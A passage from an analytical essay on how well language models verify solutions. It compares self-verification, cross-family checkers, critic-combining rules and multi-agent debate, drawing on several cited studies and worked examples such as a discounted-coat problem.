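| Strong | Weak | 40% | 75.0% | 35.0 |
| Weak | Strong | 90% | 92.3% | 2.3 |

In the example, self-verification gains about 7 points on average and checking the other model gains about 19, even though no verifier favours its own answers and the models share no more errors than chance would produce. The advantage comes entirely from one of the four pairings, in which the strong model checks the weak one. Someone using the strong model would be worse off having the weak one check it.

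Lu and colleagues average the gains over solvers without adjusting for the solvers' accuracy, so some of the cross-family advantage they report must be of this kind, though it is unclear how much. The effect also explains, without assuming any bias, why better solvers don't gain more from checking themselves. A model that is right 90 percent of the time can't gain more than 10 percentage points, however good a verifier it is.

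This objection doesn't apply to the finding that stronger models accept more of their own wrong solutions, because that finding is based on the false acceptance rate, which covers only wrong solutions and doesn't depend on how many there are. But a strong model's wrong solutions may be hard for any verifier to recognise, which could explain the finding.

### Strong models' errors are hard for most verifiers

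Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, paired every solver with every verifier, using 14 open-weight models and GPT-4o in both roles. They tested the models on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning problems. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, which gave a good estimate of how often it succeeds.

Strong models fail mostly on hard problems, which would make their errors difficult to compare with those of weak models. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only the problems on which every solver had failed at least once, and gave the verifiers one wrong solution from each solver to each problem. They repeated this with eight random selections.

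Stronger solvers' errors were harder to catch, even on the same problems. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions but only 17 percent of Qwen3-32B's. Qwen3-32B is both stronger than Llama-3.1-8B and more closely related to the verifier, so this example alone doesn't show which caused the difference. (Lu and colleagues' grid treats Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families, so the pair with 83 percent false acceptance would count as cross-family.) But rejection rates fell as solvers got stronger for nearly all the verifiers and in all three subjects, which relatedness can't explain.

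Zhou and colleagues use individual examples to explain why a strong solver's mistakes are harder to catch. A strong solver that overlooks a case early on tends to build a consistent argument on that mistake, so the whole solution reads well. A weak solver is more likely to contradict itself, which lets the verifier reject its solution without knowing the right answer.

Verifiers accepted more of the correct solutions on easy problems than on hard ones, but the share of wrong solutions they caught showed no consistent trend with difficulty. The researchers also examined individual cases and found that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, the verifier's own answer is more often wrong, which leads it to reject correct solutions that disagree with that answer.

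This explains much of what Lu and colleagues found. In self-verification, a stronger verifier is also checking a stronger solver's work, so its false acceptance rate should rise even if it has no particular bias toward its own solutions. When it checks other families, the solvers stay much the same, so its greater ability shows in the results. Verification within a family has the same problem as self-verification, because the relatives of a strong Qwen3 model are mostly strong too.

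### Separating the solver's strength from its identity

Unlike Lu and colleagues' averages, the odds ratios in *Verification Mirage* correct for how hard each solver's errors are to catch. With that correction, all six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. Each model judged the same 20,394 wrong answers in a fresh context, and the statistical model also allows for some questions being harder than others.

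However, its medical questions seem to be unusually hard to verify. In a comparison sample, the false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones.

The same study also gives some idea of the cause. For 1,503 wrong answers, the researchers had the model answer the question again without seeing its earlier answer. It got 8.3 percent right. In 75.7 percent of cases it gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it, and the rest were other errors or unclear. A model that would make the same mistake again can accept it without any favouritism. In the terms used for the coat problem, this is shared ignorance, and neither starting a fresh context nor hiding the answer removes it.

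In a further test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the verifiers also favoured their own answers when these were correct, which makes sense if a verifier accepts whatever it would have answered itself. The preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers on average, but the difference ranged from +26.0 points for Gemma-4 to −7.1 for Phi-4, so individual models don't reliably show it.

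Repeating the check didn't help much. When the researchers fed the verdicts back to the model over five turns, it corrected at most 5.9 percent of the initially wrong answers. Between 67 and 96 percent, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong but accepted.

### A verdict on the answer

The verifiers most likely saw the solver's whole response. Lu and colleagues describe the verifier's input as the problem and the "solver answer", which could mean the final answer alone. But the prompt has a slot for the solver's response, and the verifier is asked in the prompt whether the reasoning is sound and logical, which would make little sense if it saw only a final answer.

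Either way, the verifiers judged the final answer. A solution counted as correct if its answer matched the key or, for Sudoku and 3SAT, satisfied the rules. In the coat problem, a verifier that ignored the four steps, worked out 270 dollars and rejected 300 would score as well as one that found the mistake in step two. A verifier that pointed out a faulty step in a chain that reached the right answer by luck would be marked wrong. So the grid shows which verifiers recognise wrong answers, but little about which ones locate faulty steps. Zhou and colleagues' grid has the same limit.

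How well a verifier locates the wrong step could depend on model family in another way. A verifier that solves the problem by a different method may notice that the answers disagree but have more trouble following the other model's argument to find the error. This is a guess, and the step-level comparison in *Hard2Verify* doesn't settle it, because it involved only three models and two of them did worst on the same model's solutions.

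Lu and colleagues also limited outputs to 8,192 tokens and discarded solver outputs without a boxed answer. Reasoning models can easily exceed that limit on competition problems. If any did so here, the grid is missing some of their longest attempts, which probably include many of their failures.

### Picking one answer out of eight

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested newer models on a related task, using 86 AIME problems. Each model produced eight solutions to each problem and then used its own judgment to choose one. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 47 problems (54.7 percent) but chose a right one on only 36 (41.9 percent).

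GPT-5.4-mini chose correctly on about three quarters of the problems where a correct choice was possible. Jain's own measure gives lower figures because it excludes what a random choice would achieve. By that measure, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36 percent of the improvement a perfect judge would have achieved, and Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 43 percent. If the starting point is the accuracy of a single attempt, GPT-5.4-mini's must have been about 35 percent, so choosing among its own attempts raised its accuracy by around 7 points.

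Jain then let a model from the other family choose. A stronger verifier scored 3.5 points higher than self-selection, and a weaker one scored 2.3 points lower. Both verifiers came from a different family than the solver, so if difference alone were enough, both should have helped. But on 86 problems, these gaps amount to only three more correct choices and two fewer. The result fits the pattern in the larger grids, but I wouldn't rely much on it alone. I'd be equally cautious about Jain's claim that the gap widens as models get better at solving, because it is based on a comparison of two models.

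According to Jain, majority voting didn't fix the selection problem either when the eight answers varied widely. If the right answer appears once and a wrong one appears three times, voting can't select the right one, whereas a verifier can, but only if it recognises that answer as correct.

### When a stronger verifier is worth having

Zhou and colleagues found that models that are better at solving problems are generally better at verifying solutions, though how much solving ability matters depends on the problem. They measured verification by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected. A verifier that accepts everything therefore scores 50 percent.

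| Problems | How verification changes with the verifier's solving ability |
|---|---|
| Hard (10 to 30% of attempts succeed) | In mathematics, levels off at about 65%; in the other subjects, hardly changes |
| Medium (40 to 50%) | Rises steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| Easy (80 to 90%) | Rises steadily up to an ability of about 90%, then varies widely between similar models |

On medium problems, then, the best available solver is a good choice of verifier. Among strong models on easy problems, solving ability is a poor guide to verification ability, so the user has to test verification directly. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same tasks, which is another reason not to infer one ability from the other. The training experiment by Chen and colleagues also supports this, since practice at solving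 did not improve their smallest model's judgment.

The strength of the solver also limits how much a better verifier can help. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. GPT-4o's advantage was largest with weak and medium solvers on problems of medium difficulty. With Qwen2.5-72B as the solver, both verifiers missed many errors, and the gain was at most about 10 points. GPT-4o is an old model and was not far ahead of the strongest solvers in the grid, if at all, so these results don't rule out that a more capable verifier would help strong solvers. But replacing a weak verifier with a better one may achieve little until the new one is good enough to detect the errors in a convincing wrong solution.

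When the same verifier checks both solvers, the weaker one can nearly match the stronger. On fairly easy mathematics problems, GPT-4o's checking reduced the accuracy gap between Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B from 10.3 to 2.5 points. Zhou and colleagues calculated the accuracy of the accepted solutions problem by problem, so this result doesn't have the weakness of the pooled formula for verifier gain.

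### How much ability a different model can lack

The previous section's formula for missed errors separates shared misconceptions from other errors. It shows when a less capable verifier from another family is still the better choice. In self-verification, the solver and verifier are the same model, so they share every misconception. The numbers below are invented.

| Solver's errors | Missed by the solver itself | Misconceptions the other model shares | Share of the rest the other model can miss and still break even |
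|---|---|---|---|
| 60% misconceptions, 40% slips | 68% | 20% of all errors | 60% |
| 10% misconceptions, 90% slips | 28% | 5% of all errors | 24% |

In both cases the solver misses 20 percent of its own slips. When most of its errors are misconceptions, the other model can miss the errors it doesn't share at three times that rate and still do no worse as a checker. When most are slips, the other model's miss rate has to be nearly as low as the solver's. Using a different model therefore helps most with errors the solver makes every time, provided the other model doesn't make them too. For occasional slips, the checker's ability matters most, and a capable model in a fresh context may be a better checker than a weaker model from another family.

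A user can get some idea of which case applies by running the solver several times on problems with known answers and seeing whether it repeats its mistakes.

Differences between verifiers can easily be larger than a verifier's bias toward its own answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Phi-4-Multimodal accepted 46 percent of its own wrong answers, while HuatuoGPT-Vision accepted 92 percent of its own. Dividing Huatuo's odds by its odds ratio of 4.36 gives a rough estimate that it would accept about 72 percent of other models' wrong answers. So Phi-4 is stricter with its own errors than Huatuo probably is with any model's. But Phi-4 also accepted only about 64 percent of its own correct answers, compared with 97 percent for Huatuo.

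The hardest case is when the solver is already the strongest model available, because every verifier from another family is then weaker. The user can instead have the same model verify the work and give it something new to work with. *VeriHarness* (2026), a study of verification on long tasks, lists several advantages a verifier can have over a solver with the same weights. The verifier can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree, concentrate on one claim at a time, and check that claim by looking up a source or redoing a calculation, which the solver had the tools but no particular reason to do.

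*Verification Mirage* tests this idea. When the model accepted an answer but gave a different one on a fresh attempt, the researchers used the two answers only to work out what the image would have to show for either to be right. A new call to the same model then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9 percent of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but it also rejected 12.1 percent of the correct ones. For the coat problem, the equivalent would be to compare 300 dollars with 270 and ask only which price the discount applies to. A model that had made a slip would probably answer that correctly, but a model that takes every percentage from the cost price would never have produced the 270, so there would be no disagreement to trigger the check.

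## Systems that combine critics from several model families

How well a single outside verifier works depends on its ability. In Jain's test, a stronger verifier did better than self-selection and a weaker one did worse. A system that uses several models depends less on any one of them, and if the models miss different errors, together they should catch more. But it also makes many more model calls and needs a way to settle disagreements.

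There are two main arrangements. In the first, the critics work independently:

1. Each critic receives the problem and the solution, and judges the solution without seeing the other verdicts.
2. A fixed rule combines the verdicts.
3. If the rule rejects the solution, the solver tries again or a person takes over.

The second arrangement is debate, in which the models also read each other's work:

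1. Each model answers the question alone.
2. Each model receives the others' answers and reasoning, and then keeps or revises its own answer.
3. The second step repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer wins.

### Three critics and three rules

When critics are independent, the rule for combining their verdicts matters a lot. Suppose each of three critics rejects 60 percent of wrong solutions and 10 percent of correct ones. The table compares critics that miss errors independently with critics that all accept the same 30 percent of wrong solutions because they share misconceptions. Both cases use these rejection rates and assume that false alarms are independent.

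| Reject the solution if | Wrong solutions rejected, independent misses | Wrong solutions rejected, shared misconceptions | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| any critic rejects it | 94% | 70% | 27% |
| at least two reject it | 65% | 66% | 3% |
| all three reject it | 22% | 44% | 0.1% |

Using critics with different blind spots helps under the first rule, but that rule also rejects more than a quarter of the correct solutions. Under the majority rule, different blind spots make almost no difference here, because two critics still have to notice the error. The majority rule mainly reduces false alarms, from 10 percent with one critic to 3 percent with three. A developer who combines critics from three families by majority vote may therefore gain little from their differences.

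Pooling the findings of several reviewers works like the first rule. In Song's study, Claude's reviews overlapped more with each other than with reviews by GPT-5.4 and Gemini. That is promising for pooling across models, but pooling also combines the reviewers' false alarms.

### How a debate can lose the right answer

Suppose three models debate the coat problem. Model A correctly answers 270 dollars. Models B and C both take the discount from the cost price and answer 300. In the second round, A receives two solutions that agree and changes its answer to 300. B and C each receive one answer that matches their own and keep it, so the vote is now unanimous for 300.

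A vote before the debate would also have picked 300, but a judge who saw the disagreement could have chosen the correct answer, 270. After the debate, all the models give 300, so the judge no longer has a correct answer to choose, and the agreement looks like evidence that 300 is right.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, measured such losses in teams of ten copies of the same small model. The copies debated for three rounds and then voted. In the self-correction control, each copy revised its answer without seeing the other copies' answers. In another control, the copies received reasoning about unrelated problems. GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with larger, unusual numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains difficult subjects from MMLU. The table gives accuracy in percent.

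| Model and questions | One first answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

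Debate never beat self-correction, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. For Qwen, reasoning about a different problem was more useful than other agents' reasoning about the same one. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, mostly because each agent's input includes the other agents' responses.

The large gains over a single first answer are weak evidence of what self-correction itself contributes. The first GSM-Hard prompt limited the agents to four lines and the revision prompt didn't, so some of the gain probably comes from having more room to reason. Huang and colleagues criticised earlier studies for the same kind of difference between prompts. The comparison between debate and self-correction is sounder because both use the revision prompt.

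Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the damage to conformity. They report that Qwen agents adopted the majority's previous answer in 73 percent of cases on GSM-Hard and 86 percent on MMLU-Hard. These rates probably include many agents that already agreed with the majority, since Qwen teams had 87 percent agreement on MMLU-Hard before debate. Better evidence of conformity is that debate on GSM-Hard ended with more agreement than self-correction did (84 percent versus 73 percent) but lower accuracy.

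Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard looks different, because the extra text seems to have disrupted its agents' reasoning more than it persuaded them. After reading one another's responses, the agents abandoned 70 percent of their correct answers but adopted the majority answer only 27 percent of the time, and agreement fell. Self-correction solved 100 cases that debate got wrong. In 56 of them, most of the agents had been right before the debate began, so debate turned a correct team answer into a wrong one.

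Larger models seem to have this weakness too. Qwen2.5-32B scored 58.6 percent on GSM-Hard with debate and 63.0 percent with self-correction. *XYEval* (2026) reports a related weakness in much newer models when they receive misleading suggestions during a task. On SWE-bench Verified coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 90.0 to 75.5 percent and GPT-5.5 from 80.5 to 64.0 percent. Receiving a bad suggestion is different from taking part in a debate, so this shows only that others can mislead strong models too.

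### What a mixed system has to beat

All the teams in *The Cost of Consensus* table consisted of a single model, so they can't show whether a member from another family would have broken the pattern. Testing that takes two comparisons:

- **The best member alone, with the same number of calls.** It can answer several times and take a majority vote. Without this comparison, a mixed system may win just because it makes more attempts.
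- **A team made only of the best member, with the same procedure.** Without this one, the gain may come from the procedure and not from the mix of models.

The first comparison is demanding because extra calls considerably improve a single model's accuracy. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 open-weight models from 11 developers. On average, a majority vote over nine answers from the same model raised accuracy from 69.9 to 76.8 percent on MMLU and from 72.6 to 80.6 percent on CommonSenseQA. If a mixed system beats its members' single answers by seven points, the whole gain may therefore come from the extra calls rather than from mixing models.

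Both comparisons slightly favour the single model if the experimenters chose the best member after seeing the results, because a user has to choose it beforehand and may choose wrongly.

### Nine models on Humanity's Last Exam

The most favourable result for a mixed system comes from Sup, a commercial product that combines several developers' models. *Beyond Self-Checking*, a paper for a workshop at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, describes how nine models checked each other on 1,369 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The system works roughly as follows:

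1. Several models answer the question.
2. The system estimates its confidence in each answer, and in parts of it, from the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. Some developers don't disclose these, and for their models the system uses other estimates, according to *Show HN*, a post by Sup's developer on the forum Hacker News.
3. Other models check the answers. The system prefers checkers whose errors have a low correlation with the solver's.
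4. The system assembles a final answer from the parts it is most confident in. It tries again if confidence is too low or the models disagree strongly.

Sup answered 52.15 percent of the questions correctly, 7.41 points more than the best single model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Gemini's score covers only 1,332 of the 1,369 questions, but Sup would still have led by 5.9 points if Gemini had answered the other 37 correctly. These figures come from the company that sells Sup.

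Cross-checking accounts for the smaller part of the 7.4-point gain. Selecting among the models' answers by confidence alone scored about 49.2 percent, 2.92 points below the full system. So roughly 4.5 points came from having nine models' answers and a reasonable way to choose between them. Checking and assembling added the remaining 2.9 points, or about 40 questions.

The paper emphasises that Sup produced correct answers to questions that every model had got wrong. This happened three times, so for nearly all of those 40 questions, some model already had the right answer and the full system was better at choosing it. The three successes could also be luck, because the system retries when its confidence is low.

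Sup AI's results page lists each model's own score but doesn't include either of the two comparisons, one in which Gemini makes as many calls as the whole system and one in which copies of Gemini go through the same procedure. In Jain's test, which used different problems, GPT-5.4-mini gained about 7 points by choosing among eight of its own attempts. That gain is about as large as Sup's lead.

The case for using different families also looks weaker because one pair of models from different developers is nearly as correlated as two models from the same family. *Beyond Self-Checking* gives a correlation of 0.54 across families and 0.77 within them. On Sup AI's page, 0.54 is the figure for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, but the figure for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, which also come from different developers, is 0.75.

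Still, a weaker model can solve questions that stronger ones miss. Grok 4, with an accuracy of only 29 percent, solved 16 questions that no other model solved, while GPT-5 Pro, with 40 percent, solved 9 such questions. It would be useful to know whether Grok 4 solves its 16 again on a second attempt. If it doesn't, another model might have solved some of them with an extra attempt.

### Mixed teams in debate

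*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of three different models with teams of three copies of one of those models. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the teams used three kinds of debate. In standard debate, the agents read each other's answers. In the second kind, one agent has to argue against another, and in the third, each agent uses a different reasoning strategy.

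The table shows average accuracy in percent on three sets of text questions and three sets of questions about images. The published figures for the strongest team don't match the benchmark's main results, so the last column shows them recalculated from those results.

| Debate and questions | Weakest single-model team | Mixed team | Strongest single-model team, as published | Strongest, recalculated |
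|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, text | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| Opposing roles, text | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 | 68.2 |
| Different strategies, text | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 | 70.6 |
| Standard, images | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 | 61.6 |
| Opposing roles, images | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| Different strategies, images | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 | 61.1 |

In the published figures, the mixed team beats the best member's own team once, ties once and loses four times. The one win is by 3.6 points, which shrinks to 0.1 after the recalculation. No mixed team is clearly better in either set of figures. But every mixed team is much closer to the strongest team than to the weakest, so mixing is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best.

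The benchmark also allows an approximate version of the first comparison. Standard debate uses six answers, from three agents in two rounds. With five answers and a majority vote, InternLM3-8B averages 72.7 percent on the same text questions, almost the same as the mixed team's 72.9. On the image questions, InternVL3-8B scores 59.9 percent with the same method, two points less than the mixed team. The image result slightly favours mixing, though the mixed team had one more answer.

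Li and colleagues also examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65 of them, the agents had reinforced each other's wrong assumptions. In 17, the right answer came up but the system didn't select it. A correct agent can have given in to a wrong majority in at most the remaining 18. In this sample, then, conformity was less common than agents reinforcing each other's wrong assumptions, as one would expect from models that share many errors.

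### Voting without the debate

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether debate itself helps when the models and the number of answers stay the same. They formed 80 teams of three different models. Each team debated for three rounds, producing nine answers per problem. In the control, each team's models gave nine answers without seeing each other's, and a majority vote determined the final answer.

Debate scored 88.4 percent and voting 89.4 percent, averaged over mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The 1.04-point difference is small but statistically reliable, and a second selection of problems gave almost the same result. Teams of four models did about equally well with either method. With copies of a single model, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting over nine answers and took 1.6 times as long.

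During the debates, agents changed wrong answers to right ones about twice as often as the reverse. Mixed teams overturned 64 percent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43 percent for single-model teams, so diversity seems to help teams recover from early errors. Almost all the improvement came from the first exchange of answers. Voting still performed slightly better than debate, probably because a majority among nine independent answers is less often wrong to begin with than a majority among three.

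In 19 combinations of team and task, mixed teams of weaker models debating knowledge questions beat their best member's single answer by at least 10 points. The average gain in these cases was 13.5 points for debate and 16.4 for voting over the same models. However, each team had nine answers and the best member had only one. Nine answers from one model typically add 7 or 8 points on such questions, so perhaps half of the gain would remain if the best member also had nine, and probably less, because these are the cases where the teams did best.

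A team's accuracy depended mainly on how strong its members were. Teams of three strong models reached 93.7 percent, teams of three medium ones 87.0 and teams of three weak ones 75.6. The study tested only small models, most with no more than 35 billion parameters.

Giving copies of one model different personalities is simpler than using different models, but it can lower accuracy. When Ferreira and colleagues told debating agents to adopt personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, average accuracy fell from 84.4 percent in ordinary debate to 81.9 percent. The loss was greatest when the three personas were nearly identical, so role-playing itself, rather than the variety of roles, seems to have caused it.

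Some apparent failures of debate come from the way experimenters run it. The text that each agent receives grows with every round, and a reasoning model may reach its token limit before it can answer. In an early version of the single-model comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points. The gap shrank to 0.06 points after they reran the affected debates with a higher limit. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Ministral's deficit on MMLU-Hard fell from 26 points to 3 when agents could write 1,024 tokens instead of 350. Older negative results on debate may have the same flaw, particularly where the models reason at length.

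### When the new member is much stronger

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain from a mixed team. Three agents debated for five rounds, and in the mixed teams a model from another family replaced one of the three. The table gives final accuracy, apparently for the original model's agents only, since the mixed and unmixed teams start at nearly the same accuracy.

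| Original model | Replacement for one agent | Problems | Unmixed team | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | gpt-oss-120b | Hard problems from MATH | 41.8% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | gpt-oss-120b | Hard problems from MATH | 74.8% | 81.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | GSM8K | 40.1% | 43.7% |

The Llama-3.1-70B agents started at 44 percent accuracy in both teams. When they worked only with each other, they rarely changed an answer, and 89 percent of the changes led to a wrong one. Since accuracy fell by only about two points in the first exchange, most of those changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another. With gpt-oss-120b in the team, the Llama agents changed their answers more than three times as often, and 65 percent of the changes led to the right answer.

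The same willingness to follow other agents causes trouble in *The Cost of Consensus*, but here the agents had solutions worth following. An agent that never changed its answer after reading the others' couldn't be corrected by them. It needs to switch more readily to a right answer than to a wrong one, and the Llama agents evidently did when they read gpt-oss-120b's solutions.

The experiment doesn't show that the Llama agents needed a model from a different family. gpt-oss-120b is a newer model with reasoning training, and the study includes neither its score alone nor a team of three copies of it. If it can solve 75 percent of these problems by itself, a user would be better off dropping the two Llama agents. The gain was much smaller for GPT-4.1, which was already at 76 percent before the debate, as one would expect if the benefit came mainly from the added model's greater ability. Replacing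 one Llama agent with a stronger Llama model that solves as many of the problems as gpt-oss-120b does could separate the two explanations.
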